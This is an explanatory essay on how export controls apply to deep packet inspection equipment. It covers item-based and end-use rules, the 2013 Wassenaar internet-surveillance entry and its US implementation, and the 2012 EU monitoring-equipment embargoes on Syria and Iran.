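# End-use controls and item-based controls on general-purpose network technology

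## How export controls work and what deep packet inspection equipment does

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. An item-based control requires a licence for anything that matches a technical description. An end-user control depends on who the customer is, and an end-use control depends on what the customer will do with the product. The choice between these controls matters a great deal for general-purpose network equipment, but little for a missile guidance unit, because few people want one for anything other than guiding missiles.

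In a hypothetical but ordinary sale, a mobile operator buys a box that sorts the traffic on its network by application. Video fills the network every evening, so its engineers set the box to limit the speed of each video stream between seven and eleven. Two years later, protests break out in the capital, the interior ministry calls the operator, and an engineer enters a new rule that blocks a messaging service. Nothing has crossed a border since the original shipment, and the hardware is the same.

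### From packet to action

The equipment performs deep packet inspection, or DPI. Data crosses the internet in packets, each with a header that carries addresses and a payload that carries content. Ordinary routing needs only the header. A survey of censorship methods from the IETF, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, defines DPI as any analysis of a packet beyond its IP address and port number. *Fingerprinting Deep Packet Inspection Devices by Their Ambiguities* (Xue, Huremagic and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of a DPI device into four steps.

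The first is capture, in which the device either sits in the path of the traffic, so that every packet passes through it, or receives a copy from a mirror switch or a splitter on the fibre. An in-path device can drop or rewrite packets, but one that receives only a copy cannot stop the originals and can interfere only by injecting forged packets.

Next the device identifies the traffic by reassembling packets into a flow and comparing it with signatures, which are patterns typical of a particular application. Encryption makes this harder but does not prevent it. A browser opening a secure connection usually sends the site's name unencrypted, and packet sizes differ between a video and a text chat. The device can therefore often tell that a subscriber is using a certain messaging service, even though it cannot read the messages.

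The device then looks up which of the operator's rules fits the flow. Each rule pairs a condition (which application, which subscribers, which hours) with an action.

Last, the device acts on the traffic. H3C's *DPI Configuration Guide*, the manual for a line of firewalls from a Chinese manufacturer, lists the available actions as permit, drop, block source, reset, capture and log. These firewalls are smaller than the equipment that carriers install, but the actions are similar. Capture copies traffic, and logging keeps a record of it. A reset sends each end of a connection a forged message that the other end has closed it. Operators can also use DPI to slow a flow, and an in-path device can alter its contents.

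None of these actions is specific to censorship. In 2007 the American cable company Comcast injected resets to interrupt BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol, in order to manage traffic. China's national filtering system, the Great Firewall, injects resets to break connections that carry banned material. The IETF survey describes both cases, and also reports that Iran slowed SSH, a protocol for encrypted remote login, until it was unusable. This is the same action as the evening video rule, applied to a different application and with a lower speed limit. An export official who examined only the reset function could not have determined whether it would be used to manage traffic or to censor.

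The two uses differ in their data, which can arrive after the sale. H3C issues new signature files that a device can download automatically, customers can write their own signatures, and the operator supplies the rules. Xue and colleagues criticise earlier attempts to identify devices by the websites they block, because the same device could easily load different policies elsewhere. Their own method sends oddly formed packets and observes how each product handles them. For two open-source inspection programs, these responses stayed remarkably stable over several years and major releases. A product can therefore remain identifiable while its use changes completely. Standards also treat policy data separately. ITU (2012), the United Nations telecommunications agency's requirements for DPI, has separate headings for policy rules, signature management and traffic control, and ITU's *Deep packet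 inspection* (2024) is entirely about maintaining the store of policy information.

A dual-use item is a product with both civilian uses and military, security or repressive ones. DPI equipment is a strong example. Anderson observed in *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies* (2015) that the products governments use for censorship are also common in networks that cache popular content or defend against attacks, even in countries with human-rights problems.

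### When a sale needs a licence

Western governments coordinated lists of restricted goods against the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement now among 42 governments, took over that work in 1996, and its lists are used in drawing up national and European ones. Alongside the lists, governments developed rules based on how goods would be used, chiefly to stop ordinary industrial goods from reaching weapons programmes.

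The American system shows the parts clearly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on dual-use items, starts from a presumption of freedom: under BIS's *Part 736*, a company needs no licence unless the regulations affirmatively require one. A companion guide, BIS's *Part 732*, turns the possible triggers into plain questions. What is the item? Where is it going? Who will receive it, and what will they do with it? (A fifth question concerns other conduct, such as financing a weapons project.)

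The exporter begins with the control list, the official list of items that may need a licence. Each entry has a code and one or more reasons for control. Entry 6A007, for example, covers gravity meters, which are controlled for national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism reasons. The exporter looks up those reasons on a chart of countries, and an X in the cell for the destination means that the sale needs a licence unless an exception applies. An item-based control therefore usually depends on the destination as well as the item. Products that BIS regulates but that match no entry fall into a residual class, EAR99.

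Exporting an EAR99 product can still be prohibited, because BIS's rules on destinations, users and uses also apply to unlisted items. An embargo restricts trade with a whole country or region; the guide's examples of comprehensive embargoes are Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. An end-user listing restricts trade with a named party. The best-known list is the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign parties that may not receive US-controlled items without a licence. BIS added the DPI maker Sandvine to it in 2024.

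A catch-all clause requires a licence for unlisted items when the exporter knows or suspects a prohibited use or user. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, governments adopted such clauses because lists are hard to keep current when technology changes quickly, and because a product just outside a technical threshold may still serve the prohibited purpose. Before 2021 the European Union had three catch-all clauses, covering weapons of mass destruction, military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military equipment. It then added a fourth for cyber-surveillance items that may be used for repression.

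Once any trigger applies, the exporter must apply for a licence and provide evidence about the transaction. Officials can grant the licence, attach conditions or refuse it, and for some buyers they start from a presumption of denial. Breaking a condition is an offence in itself. Officials could in principle license the operator's deep packet inspection equipment on condition that nobody uses it to block messaging, but they would need a way to find out if someone did.

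Many controls also depend on the phrase "specially designed", which limits them to products developed for the controlled purpose and excludes those that can merely serve it. In 2013 BIS adopted, as far as it could, a common definition for the American dual-use and arms lists. Its main branch covers an item that, as a result of its development, has "properties peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding" the functions in a list entry, and a further branch covers parts and accessories for listed goods. Under the EU's guidelines on its 2021 clause, SIPRI reports, the test is the main purpose for which the product was developed and designed, even if it has other possible uses. The invented box probably falls outside the European definition, because its designers built it to manage traffic, but under the American one more depends on how the list entry describes the function. Anderson thinks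 that in practice the phrase raises the threshold for control, so products with only an incidental controlled use are less likely to need a licence.

### Who has to know what

Under an item-based control, whether a sale needs a licence depends on the seller's product, not on the customer's intentions. The seller must classify the product correctly, and an honest mistake does not remove the need for a licence. But the seller has the specifications and can ask BIS for a classification, which BIS must provide. Lists appeal to industry mainly because a company can determine whether it needs a licence before it has a buyer.

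A country-based control depends on the final destination, which is usually easy to establish for a large installation and harder for small goods that pass through distributors. Of the American prohibitions on listed items, embargoed destinations, and prohibited users and uses, only the last contains the word "knowingly."

With an end-user listing, the government investigates and publishes a name, and the seller checks its customers against the list. The weakness is that a listed company can buy through a subsidiary with another name. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that extended the restrictions to foreign firms in which listed parties together hold 50% or more, directly or indirectly. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, describes how BIS suspended the rule that November as part of a trade deal with China. BIS's *Extension of the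 Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027. If the rule had stayed in force, much of the investigating would have moved from the government to sellers, who would have had to trace shareholdings through several layers and add them up.

An end-use control depends on something only the customer may know, but American law does not require the exporter to be certain of it. The definition of "knowledge" that BIS (2004) described as current at the time included "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". The guidance in Part 732 requires exporters to do little to acquire that awareness. Absent "red flags", meaning suspicious circumstances in the transaction, the exporter may rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to check it. If a red flag appears, the exporter must inquire, and if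 the doubt remains, must either drop the sale or put the facts before BIS. An exporter may not deliberately avoid learning about the end use, for instance by having its sales staff discourage customers from discussing what the product is for.

BIS's red flags are better suited to detecting smuggling than censorship. They include a small bakery ordering sophisticated lasers, a customer declining routine installation and training or offering cash for a very expensive item, and a freight company listed as the final destination. The hypothetical operator would raise none of these. Network traffic equipment fits its business, it wants the installation and training, and the equipment ships to its own address. Many of the later flags concern advanced chips, and none of the 29 mentions censorship. Even a seller who knew how the interior ministry planned to use the equipment would need a licence on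 end-use grounds only if the law prohibited that use.

The operator may have had no plan to block anything when the box left the factory, in which case the seller had no such plan to discover. The seller may be better placed to learn of one later. Anderson notes that surveillance systems depend heavily on their suppliers for service and updates, which lets suppliers follow changes in a customer's needs and in where the equipment sits in the network. A DPI box that downloads signature files from its maker creates a similar but weaker connection, since the download need not reveal the customer's rules. Outsiders now find it harder to identify the equipment. Researchers once identified many devices by the vendor's name on the page that a blocked user saw, but Xue and colleagues report that censorship through such pages has fallen by more than 85% in six years, replaced by silent drops and generic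 resets.

### Two ways for a rule to go wrong

Any rule of this kind can restrict harmless sales (overcontrol) or let harmful ones through (undercontrol). To illustrate the trade-off, suppose companies make 100 sales of DPI equipment in a year and 10 of the buyers will use it for repression. A broad item-based rule covers nearly every carrier-sized box that can recognise applications, while a narrow one covers only boxes developed for surveillance or censorship.

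| Illustrative figures | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sales that need a licence | 80 | 5 |
| Harmful sales caught | 9 | 3 |
| Harmful sales missed (undercontrol) | 1 | 7 |
| Harmless sales restricted (overcontrol) | 71 | 2 |

The narrow rule misses seven of the ten harmful sales because ordinary traffic-management equipment is enough for those buyers. The broad rule catches six more, but it also requires licences for 69 more harmless sales, or 11.5 for each additional harmful one. Whether the broad rule is better depends on how bad it is to miss a harmful sale compared with restricting a harmless one. If officials grant most licences within weeks, harmless buyers lose a little time and the broad rule looks reasonable. It looks much worse if applications take a year, or if sellers stop serving whole countries to avoid applying. Catching a sale also only gives officials the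 chance to refuse it, and they may be no better than the seller at predicting what the operator will do in two years.

In principle, an end-use control avoids this trade-off, because its wording can cover exactly the ten harmful sales. Its errors come from missing information. If sellers recognise only four of the ten bad buyers, six harmful sales go through, nearly as many as under the narrow list. If sellers also turn away eight innocent customers out of caution, the result is overcontrol that no official chose. Better drafting can reduce the errors of an item-based rule, but an end-use rule improves mainly when sellers, or the officials who warn them, learn more about customers.

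The table also leaves out competition. Anderson warned that a broad definition would burden manufacturers in a market where suppliers outside the Wassenaar Arrangement offer ample alternatives and show less restraint. A refused buyer may order from one of them. The exporter would then count a harmful sale as stopped in its own statistics, even though the messaging service still gets blocked.

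## The Wassenaar definition of internet surveillance systems, and why technical limits miss configurable equipment

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added an item-based control on internet surveillance to their dual-use list. A year earlier they had listed equipment that intercepts mobile phones. According to the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), the Libyan regime's use of interception tools prompted that step. The 2013 entry, numbered 5.A.1.j in the Wassenaar list and 5A001.j in the European and American lists, covers systems that collect internet traffic on a large scale, make it searchable by person and chart who is in contact with whom. It does not cover a DPI box that an operator buys to manage video traffic, even if a government later uses it to block a messaging service nationwide.

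The wording of this entry has barely changed since 2013. Members revise the lists every year, most recently in December 2025 according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page. The list that the EU (2025) published that November and the UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) both carry the 2013 text.

### What the entry requires

An exporter must check equipment against six conditions and three exclusions. To meet the conditions, the equipment must operate on a large network and perform analysis, extraction and indexing there. It must also be "specially designed" to search by person and map relationships. A general database program that happens to allow a search by surname would not meet that design test.

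The vaguest condition is that the equipment must work on a "carrier class" network, for which the entry gives only an example, a "national grade IP backbone". Anderson suspected that the example was based on countries such as Iran, Libya and Syria, where traffic was intercepted at a few state-controlled international links. But growing traffic makes it harder to inspect everything at one point, and states have been moving their equipment closer to the companies that connect subscribers. He urged officials to define "carrier class" by capacity and type of connection, so that it would include those companies' networks and exclude private business networks.

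The Wassenaar definition covers only systems that analyze traffic at the application layer, the top level in a standard seven-layer model of network communication, where emails, web pages and calls are found. Nearly all deep packet inspection (DPI) equipment does this.

The equipment must then extract "selected metadata and application content". Metadata is information about a communication, such as its time, size and endpoints, while application content includes voice, video, messages and attachments. The requirement to extract both has come to matter more as encryption has spread. The Council of the European Union accepts that much internet communication is now encrypted by default, and points out that addresses and the frequency and size of exchanges can still reveal links between people and the sites they visit. A system that used only this metadata could be very useful to a secret police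 force, but read literally, the entry would not cover it because it extracts no application content. The Council's own summary of the entry uses the phrase "metadata content", which leaves it unclear whether both are required.

Indexing means organising the extracted data so that someone can find it later. A device that identifies a flow, applies a rule to it and keeps no record of it does not index data.

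The searches must use "hard selectors", which are data related to an individual, such as a name, email address, phone number or group affiliation. A search for everything a particular journalist sent last month meets this requirement, but a search for all BitTorrent traffic does not.

Finally, the equipment must map the relationships of a person or group. For example, a patent held by Verint, an interception company, describes a system that passively monitors traffic between users and a social network's servers and uses it to gradually rebuild part of the network's database of profiles. The system's operator can then identify people associated with a target without the social network's help.

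The entry excludes equipment specially designed for marketing, for network quality of service (managing speed, delay and lost packets) or for quality of experience (how well an application works for the user).

A product has to meet all six conditions, as BIS confirmed in its 2015 proposal to adopt the entry, published in the Federal Register as *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. BIS added that American rules also prohibit exporting equipment that the exporter intends to be combined with other equipment into a system that meets the description. The entry itself also covers specially designed components, so a seller cannot avoid it simply by shipping a surveillance system in parts.

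The table applies the conditions to an analysis suite of the kind that vendors sell to government monitoring centres, and to the mobile operator's traffic-management box after the interior ministry has ordered the operator to block a messaging service nationwide.

| Condition | Surveillance analysis suite | Traffic-management box used for blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier-class network | Yes | Yes |
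| Application-layer analysis | Yes | Yes |
| Extraction of metadata and content | Yes | Little or none, though some models can copy or log traffic |
| Indexing of what it extracts | Yes | No |
| Designed for searches by person | Yes | No |
| Designed to map relationships | Yes | No |
| Exclusion | None | Quality of service |
| Result | Caught | Not caught |

The box falls outside the entry because it fails several conditions, and failing any one would be enough. This would be true even if the ministry had stated its plan in the purchase order, because the conditions concern functions and design. An official who wanted to stop the sale would need another legal ground.

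### Anderson's review of the products

In 2015 Anderson compared the new entry with sales brochures, technical documents and public accounts of surveillance systems. He identified 14 products or vendors that deserved close scrutiny under it, among them Amesys's EAGLE, Narus's nSystem, Vastech's ZEBRA and SS8's Communications Insight. In their marketing, the vendors referred to intelligence work and monitoring centres and used phrases such as "target development". SS8 advertised social network analysis across its product range.

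He found that the equipment behind most of the public controversies fell outside the entry. Blue Coat, Sandvine and Utimaco products did not map relationships. He put Qosmos's ixMachine, a traffic-analysis device, under the service-quality exclusion, and the advertising systems of Phorm, NebuAd and Front Porch under the marketing exclusion. The mapping condition narrowed the entry most, and in his view it separated systems for mass intelligence-gathering from those for "lawful interception", in which an operator hands over the communications of particular targets at the authorities' request.

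In Syria, the Italian company Area contracted to supply the state telecommunications company with a monitoring centre built from several suppliers' parts. Qosmos devices were to collect and classify the traffic, Utimaco's software was to store it, and Area's MCR Studio was to find direct and indirect relationships among the people under surveillance. Anderson concluded that MCR Studio was the part most likely to need a licence under the entry, and he was not sure the entry would cover the installation without it. A customer might also get relationship mapping from another product, since Utimaco's brochures promoted exporting data to IBM's i2 Analyst's Notebook for that purpose. The American rule on combining equipment could cover such a sale, but only if the exporter intended the combination.

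Anderson's judgments about which products the entry covers are less certain than his reading of its text. He relied largely on material published by vendors, and noted that there was little public information on any particular device's analytical abilities. Licensing authorities could inspect a product and disagree with him. His conclusion about ordinary DPI equipment is firmer because it hardly depends on vendor material. The entry requires relationship mapping, which classifying or blocking traffic does not involve.

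The exclusions were more disputed. Anderson (2014), in *Recommendations for the Implementation of the 2013 Wassenaar Arrangement Changes*, a submission written with four advocacy groups, called the definition extremely narrow and warned that vendors could misuse the service-quality terms to exempt harmful equipment. A year later he was less worried. The entry does not cover a DPI device that cannot map relationships, so relabelling one as a service-quality product gains the vendor nothing. The exclusions matter only for a product that meets all six conditions, and he thought a company like Narus would struggle to pass off retaining traffic wholesale as marketing.

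Security products are a harder case. Narus and Glimmerglass sold similar technology to private companies for detecting attacks and finding disloyal employees, which also involves linking a person's activity across many connections. The entry has no exclusion for network security, and Anderson argued that such products remain covered if their design suits them to indexing and mapping, however customers use them. This is overcontrol, but on a small scale, since few products are involved.

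A neighbouring entry, 5D001.e, now covers some of the software that 5A001.j could miss. The software must be specially designed or modified for law-enforcement monitoring, use hard selectors to search data that a communications provider has handed over, and map relationships or track people's locations. It need not extract anything from a carrier-class network itself. But the UK and EU lists exclude mediation devices, which receive an interception request and deliver the results, and software for billing and service quality. The entry does not cover blocking either.

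### Eight years to an American rule

The United States published its version of the internet surveillance control in October 2021, almost eight years after agreeing to the text. In 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had proposed to require a licence for every destination except Canada. It received almost 300 comments, most of them about a companion control on "intrusion software", the tools for breaking into computers and phones. Security researchers and companies feared that this control would hinder legitimate work, and American negotiators went back to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017 to change it. The internet surveillance entry attracted far fewer comments, according to BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021), but it was part of the same proposal and was delayed with the rest. Crowell's *Close of Comments on Commerce Cyber Rule* (2022) reports that BIS then postponed the start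 from January to 7 March 2022 to give industry more time. The American wording, set out in Akin Gump's *New Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2022), has the same conditions and exclusions as the European one.

The final licence requirement was much lighter than the 2015 proposal. A new exception allows sellers to export listed surveillance systems to most destinations without applying for a licence. It excludes embargoed countries, government customers in several groups of countries that BIS treats as sensitive, and many private customers in some of those groups. So although the entry describes an item, whether a sale needs a licence depends heavily on the buyer.

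The exception also has an end-use condition. Sellers cannot rely on the exception when they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item to compromise an information system without permission from the system's owner or operator. This condition fits hacking tools well but fits 5A001.j badly, because an operator that lets the security services install a surveillance suite on its network has presumably given permission.

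### Blocking and surveillance need different equipment

To block a messaging service, a device has to recognise a flow and interfere with it within moments. It does not need to copy the messages, identify their senders or keep a record of the flow afterwards. A surveillance system can work from a copy of the traffic without interfering with the original, and it becomes more useful the longer it keeps what it collects, because an investigator may become interested in someone only after the important conversation has happened.

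The 2013 entry describes surveillance, and Anderson read its focus on content as leaving out the blocking of sites, statistics on which applications people use, and records of which addresses a subscriber contacts. If governments deleted the mapping condition, the entry would cover more interception systems, but a blocking device would still not meet the extraction and indexing conditions. If they also deleted those conditions and the one on searches by person, the entry would require only application-layer analysis on a large network, and would cover almost any DPI equipment that a carrier might buy.

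One product may be used for both blocking and surveillance. A blocking device can log each attempt to reach a forbidden site, and a log with subscriber numbers and times is a modest surveillance record. The same classification software can feed a traffic manager or an interception system. Because blocking and surveillance are separate functions, a government that wants to control both has to describe each one.

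The lists do control one kind of equipment for cutting off communication. Entry 5A001.f includes radio jammers specially designed or modified to interfere selectively with mobile services. This kind of description works because ordinary operators have little reason to jam phones, whereas they drop packets every day. The Council of the European Union does not consider these jammers cyber-surveillance items because they collect no data. The same reasoning seems to apply to a device that only blocks websites.

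The Council also writes that 5A001.f covers certain items specially designed for deep packet inspection of telecommunications systems. The entry is unlikely to cover the operator's box, because its interception paragraphs concern data sent over the air and exclude equipment designed for mobile network operators.

### Five limits that a drafter might try

Control lists cover many technologies by setting numerical thresholds. A government could try the same with deep packet inspection (DPI), without deciding what counts as surveillance.

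A technical limit applies equally to every unit of a given model. If a telephone company in a stable democracy and a state operator under an interior ministry's orders buy the same model in the same configuration, the limit cannot require a licence for one and not the other. It can still be useful if repressive buyers tend to choose different equipment, which is more true for some of the likely limits than for others.

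A limit on throughput, the amount of traffic a device can handle per second, would cover ordinary network operators and miss surveillance systems built from several smaller devices. One reason to consider such a limit is the Council's observation that people can build interception systems from general-purpose technology, but that mass interception depends on specialised parts, such as custom chips that raise the number of packets a system can process. Suppose the limit is 100 gigabits per second. A cable company with two million subscribers would exceed it just by carrying their evening video traffic. A repressive government could stay below it by using three 60-gigabit devices with a combined capacity of 180 gigabits. Syria did something similar when it pooled Blue Coat devices meant for smaller networks. A government can also order each local access provider to install a small device. A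 limit low enough to prevent this would also cover equipment used by universities and large companies.

The number of applications a device recognises reflects the buyer's commercial plans more than its politics. A mobile operator that charges separately for music, games and video needs a large catalogue of signatures. A ministry that wants to block one messaging service and a handful of tools for evading censorship could do so with twenty. Customers can also easily change the number after delivery by writing their own signatures, as the H3C manual shows. A licence requirement for the vendor's updates would not affect those signatures.

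A limit based on the ability to drop traffic comes closer to describing what a censor does, but it would also cover a hospital's firewall, which drops attack traffic. It would not cover equipment that a government uses to slow a service until people give up, as Iran did with encrypted remote logins, or a device that injects forged resets but cannot drop traffic. If a drafter added slowing and resets, the description would cover traffic management in general and still leave out equipment that a security service uses only to listen.

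Storage can be a sign of surveillance, but it works poorly as a threshold for control. Anderson observes that legitimate service-quality equipment rarely retains information about a connection once it has classified the traffic or collected its statistics, so a traffic manager that keeps a month of messages should make an official suspicious. However, a bank's security team may also keep weeks of traffic to reconstruct a break-in. A security service can buy a collection device with almost no storage and send its output to ordinary servers, much as the Syrian design used separate products for collection and storage. A storage limit would also miss censorship systems, which need to store only their rules.

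The last candidate for a technical limit is the ability to classify encrypted traffic. Operators need it to prioritise video calls, and because so much traffic is encrypted, traffic-management equipment without it would be of limited use. A censor can instead block the addresses of a service's servers or read the site names that browsers still send unencrypted. It can also block every encrypted connection it does not recognise and accept the damage to banks and businesses. Governments that are willing to accept such damage have the least need for a sophisticated classifier, so this limit would most affect ordinary operators and censors that try to avoid such damage.

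Combining the limits does not solve the problem. If the control applies only to products that exceed all four limits, for throughput, applications, dropping and encrypted traffic, it still covers the large operator's box and still misses the pooled small devices and the crude censor's equipment. Adding storage as a fifth requirement would exempt the operator, but also nearly everyone who buys equipment only for blocking. If exceeding any one limit is enough, equipment for the hospital and the bank needs a licence too.

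### Evidence of what a product was designed for

Defenders of item-based controls can reply that some functions identify a single-purpose product. Few customers outside police and intelligence agencies want a map of a whole population's contacts, and even fewer want components for handling interception warrants. The 2013 entry avoids most overcontrol because its drafters chose such functions. On this view, its narrowness is an acceptable drawback, and governments can add entries when they find other specialised products.

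The reply is persuasive for surveillance, and officials can extend it by looking beyond the specification. Anderson recommended that they also consider a product's advertising, patents, integrations, partner companies and usual customers. If an exporter claims the marketing exclusion, he said, officials should expect the equipment to insert cookies or advertisements into traffic, keep limited data for a limited time, and have no connection to the operator's interception systems. A product that passively copies all traffic and connects to a warrant system is hard to explain as an advertising tool.

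An older American control already uses a design test of this kind. It covers devices whose design makes them "primarily useful" for the surreptitious interception of communications, even if they also have innocent uses. It applies worldwide and takes precedence when a product also fits 5A001.j. Anderson noted that its enforcement had lagged behind domestic prosecutions for similar devices.

In 2009 Qosmos announced an "LI Edition" of its ixMachine, for lawful interception, at a security trade fair. By most accounts it was a tailored version of the ordinary device. An official who saw the brochure would have learned of an intended use that the hardware specification did not reveal. But Qosmos had advertised the ordinary version for interception long before then, and a customer could presumably have used that instead. The Council tells exporters to treat marketing for covert surveillance as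 a warning sign, but a vendor that knows this can leave the phrase out of its brochures. Manuals are harder to clean up, because customers need them to operate the product. Records of custom work are also harder to clean up, and Anderson found that vendors had heavily customised the Syrian and Libyan systems for their government customers.

Design evidence is weaker for blocking. One of Anderson's tests is whether a product would still be effective if the people affected knew about it. Secret surveillance generally would not be, while traffic management would. But censorship would be too, because a blocked messaging service stays blocked even if everyone knows why. Integrations and advertising also help little, since the manual for an ordinary firewall explains how to drop an application's traffic without mentioning politics. An official might find better evidence in a contract, for instance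 if a ministry had ordered a central console for sending one list of banned sites to every operator in the country.

Relying on such evidence also takes away some of the predictability that makes lists attractive to sellers. A company can read throughput off a data sheet, but it may need a lawyer to judge what its patents and partnerships imply, and two licensing officers could reach different conclusions. Several of Anderson's factors, such as whether the recipient is an intelligence agency or has known ties to one, concern the customer rather than the product. Officials who give these factors much weight are in effect applying an end-user control.

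Evidence about the customer can also go out of date. Anderson points out that Area and Amesys signed their contracts when relations with Syria and Libya were good and improving, and that equipment can be misused after delivery even if the supplier later withdraws.

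## The European embargoes on telecom monitoring equipment for Syria and Iran

In 2012 the European Union restricted a whole category of monitoring equipment for Syria and Iran, whoever the customer was. *Council Regulation (EU) No 36/2012* set the rules for Syria in January, and *Council Regulation (EU) No 264/2012* set those for Iran in March. Both name "Deep Packet Inspection equipment" and set no technical limits.

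The Syrian regulation cites "continued brutal repression" and the Iranian one cites the gravity of the human-rights situation. Neither mentions suppliers' conduct as a reason, but sales by European companies had become an embarrassment. Nokia Siemens Networks, a Finnish-German joint venture, had supplied a monitoring centre to Iran's state telephone company in 2008. The European Parliament criticised the company in February 2010, after the Iranian authorities put down protests over the 2009 election. In November 2011 Bloomberg reported that Area was still installing its monitoring centre in Syria during the crackdown there. On 1 December EU governments agreed to the Syrian restrictions.

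Both sets of rules came late. The EU first imposed sanctions on Syria in May 2011, eight months before the monitoring rules took effect, and the rules for Iran came almost three years after the Iranian election. Equipment that suppliers had already delivered could not be recalled under either regulation.

### How the two regulations work

An exporter first checks an annex, which is the same for both countries and lists 14 kinds of equipment, along with the software and technology for developing, producing or using them. Besides DPI equipment, the list includes jamming equipment, "remote infection" equipment and equipment for intercepting internet calls. Some of the names are very loose; "Pattern Recognition and Pattern Profiling equipment", for example, could describe a machine that sorts letters by postcode.

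Under a closing note, the list covers an item only to the extent that it falls within the description "internet, telephone and satellite communications interception and monitoring systems". The note defines monitoring as the "acquisition, extraction, decoding, recording, processing, analysis and archiving" of call content or network data. The note excludes the letter-sorting machine, but it is much less clear whether it excludes a traffic-management box.

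The annex also has three exclusions:

- Items already on the EU's dual-use or military lists, which have their own licensing rules.
- Software that anyone can buy from a shop or website and install without much help from the supplier.
- Software in the public domain.

The last two keep ordinary consumer programs out of the embargo. They also leave a gap, because anyone can download open-source DPI software for free, and a capable state operator could run it on ordinary servers.

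The embargo annex excluded dual-use items. When the EU later added the Wassenaar entry on internet surveillance to its dual-use list, the most specialised surveillance suites therefore dropped out of the annex, at least on a literal reading. They still needed a dual-use licence, but the embargo's duty to refuse no longer applied to them. The same is true of network equipment that is on the dual-use list only because of its encryption.

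If an item is in the annex, nobody may sell or send it to anyone in the country, or for use there, without prior authorisation from a national authority. This applies to direct and indirect sales, wherever the item was made. The authority must refuse, even without proof, if it has "reasonable grounds to determine" that the government, or someone acting for it, would use the item to monitor or intercept internet or telephone communications. If it approves a sale, it must tell the other member states and the European Commission within four weeks. The article does not require it to report refusals, so a company refused in one country could apply in another, where officials might not know about the refusal.

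The Council of the European Union set different rules for other goods in the Syrian regulation. It banned listed equipment for internal repression, except for humanitarian or protective use. It also banned equipment for the oil industry, but let companies complete contracts they had won before 19 January 2012. The article on monitoring equipment has no exception for existing contracts, so a supplier halfway through installing a listed system needed permission to finish.

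A separate article covers support after delivery. Without authorisation, companies may not provide technical assistance, maintenance or finance for the listed equipment, or install, operate or update its software. They also may not provide interception or monitoring services to the government. For configurable equipment, these limits may matter more than the restriction on sales. If a DPI box has been running in Damascus for two years when the regulation takes effect, its maker needs the authority's approval to keep sending new signature files. Without them, the box still works but gets worse at recognising applications as they change, unless the operator writes its own signatures.

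### A broad list for a fixed country

The embargoes combine an item-based control with a fixed destination and an end-use test. The annex describes items in broad terms, the destination country determines which sales need permission, and the expected use determines whether officials must refuse it. The Syrian regulation also contains an end-user control, a list of people and organisations whose assets the EU froze. The list includes the Scientific Studies and Research Center, which the Council of the European Union accused of helping the army obtain equipment for the surveillance and repression of demonstrators, and five of the Center's front companies.

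A loosely written list is tolerable when it applies only to particular countries. In the earlier illustration of 100 DPI sales a year, a broad rule for all destinations restricted 71 harmless sales. Suppose that three of the 100 sales are to Syria and Iran. A broad rule limited to those two countries can restrict at most three harmless sales. But even if all three buyers intend repression, the embargo does not cover the other seven harmful sales, which go to other countries.

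The design also divides the work sensibly. A seller can usually tell from the destination and the type of equipment that it should apply for authorisation, without predicting what the customer will do. Officials make that prediction, and they may have diplomatic reports and intelligence that the seller lacks. The outcome of an application is harder to foresee, because two national authorities could view the same telephone company differently. This uncertainty probably mattered little to most companies, since Syria was a small market and many would have preferred to leave it.

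### Equipment used only for blocking

Suppose the mobile operator from the earlier example is Syrian, and the interior ministry wants the new box only to block a messaging service, not to monitor anyone. Two parts of the regulation are relevant to this sale, and they may lead to different conclusions.

The first is the scope of the annex, and there is a good case that it includes the box. The annex lists DPI equipment, and a box that recognises a messaging service has to process and analyse network data. The definition of monitoring includes both activities. The annex also lists jamming equipment, which disrupts communication without collecting anything. If the closing note excluded all equipment that only disrupts, the jamming item would cover almost nothing.

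However, the definition joins its seven verbs with "and", which could mean that a system must do all seven. A box that archives nothing would then fall outside it. "Interception and monitoring systems" is also an unnatural description of a device that only drops packets. The annex probably still covers most real DPI boxes, because the 2012 regulations apply it to equipment which "may be used" for monitoring, and most such boxes can copy or log traffic. A device that can only block traffic would be a doubtful case.

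Officials must refuse the sale if they expect the government to monitor or intercept communications, but the regulation does not mention blocking there. If they were sure that the ministry would only block, they would not have to refuse. They still could, because the regulation never requires them to approve a sale, but the exporter could reasonably argue that its sale had passed the only test in the regulation.

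EU governments knew about blocking when they wrote these rules. The Iranian regulation also froze the assets of the communications minister, Reza Taghipour. The Council of the European Union's reasons included occasions when mobile lines and text messaging were blocked, satellite channels were jammed, and the internet was suspended locally or slowed down. Governments therefore punished a minister partly for disruption in the same regulation whose equipment test concerned only surveillance. They may have assumed that disruption and surveillance go together, as they often do.

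### The American route

The United States already restricted nearly all its trade with Iran and most exports to Syria, so it had little need for a new list of equipment. Its new measures mainly targeted foreign companies and the agencies carrying out the repression.

The term "sensitive technology" comes from a 2010 US law on Iran. It means technology that the president determines is to be used specifically to restrict the free flow of unbiased information in Iran, or to disrupt, monitor or otherwise restrict the speech of its people. The law barred companies that exported it to Iran from winning US government contracts. A second law, in August 2012, added sanctions on suppliers of such technology and extended the approach to Syria.

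In April 2012 President Obama signed Executive Order 13606. It allowed the Treasury to freeze the American assets of anyone who had operated technology for disrupting, monitoring or tracking computers or networks in ways that could assist serious human-rights abuses by the Syrian or Iranian government. It also covered anyone who had supplied goods or services likely to be used that way. The order's first list had seven names, none of them a foreign equipment maker. They included Iran's Revolutionary Guards, the Syrian mobile operator Syriatel and Datak Telecom, an Iranian internet provider. The EU had already frozen Syriatel's assets in September 2011, but on the ground that it helped to finance the Syrian government.

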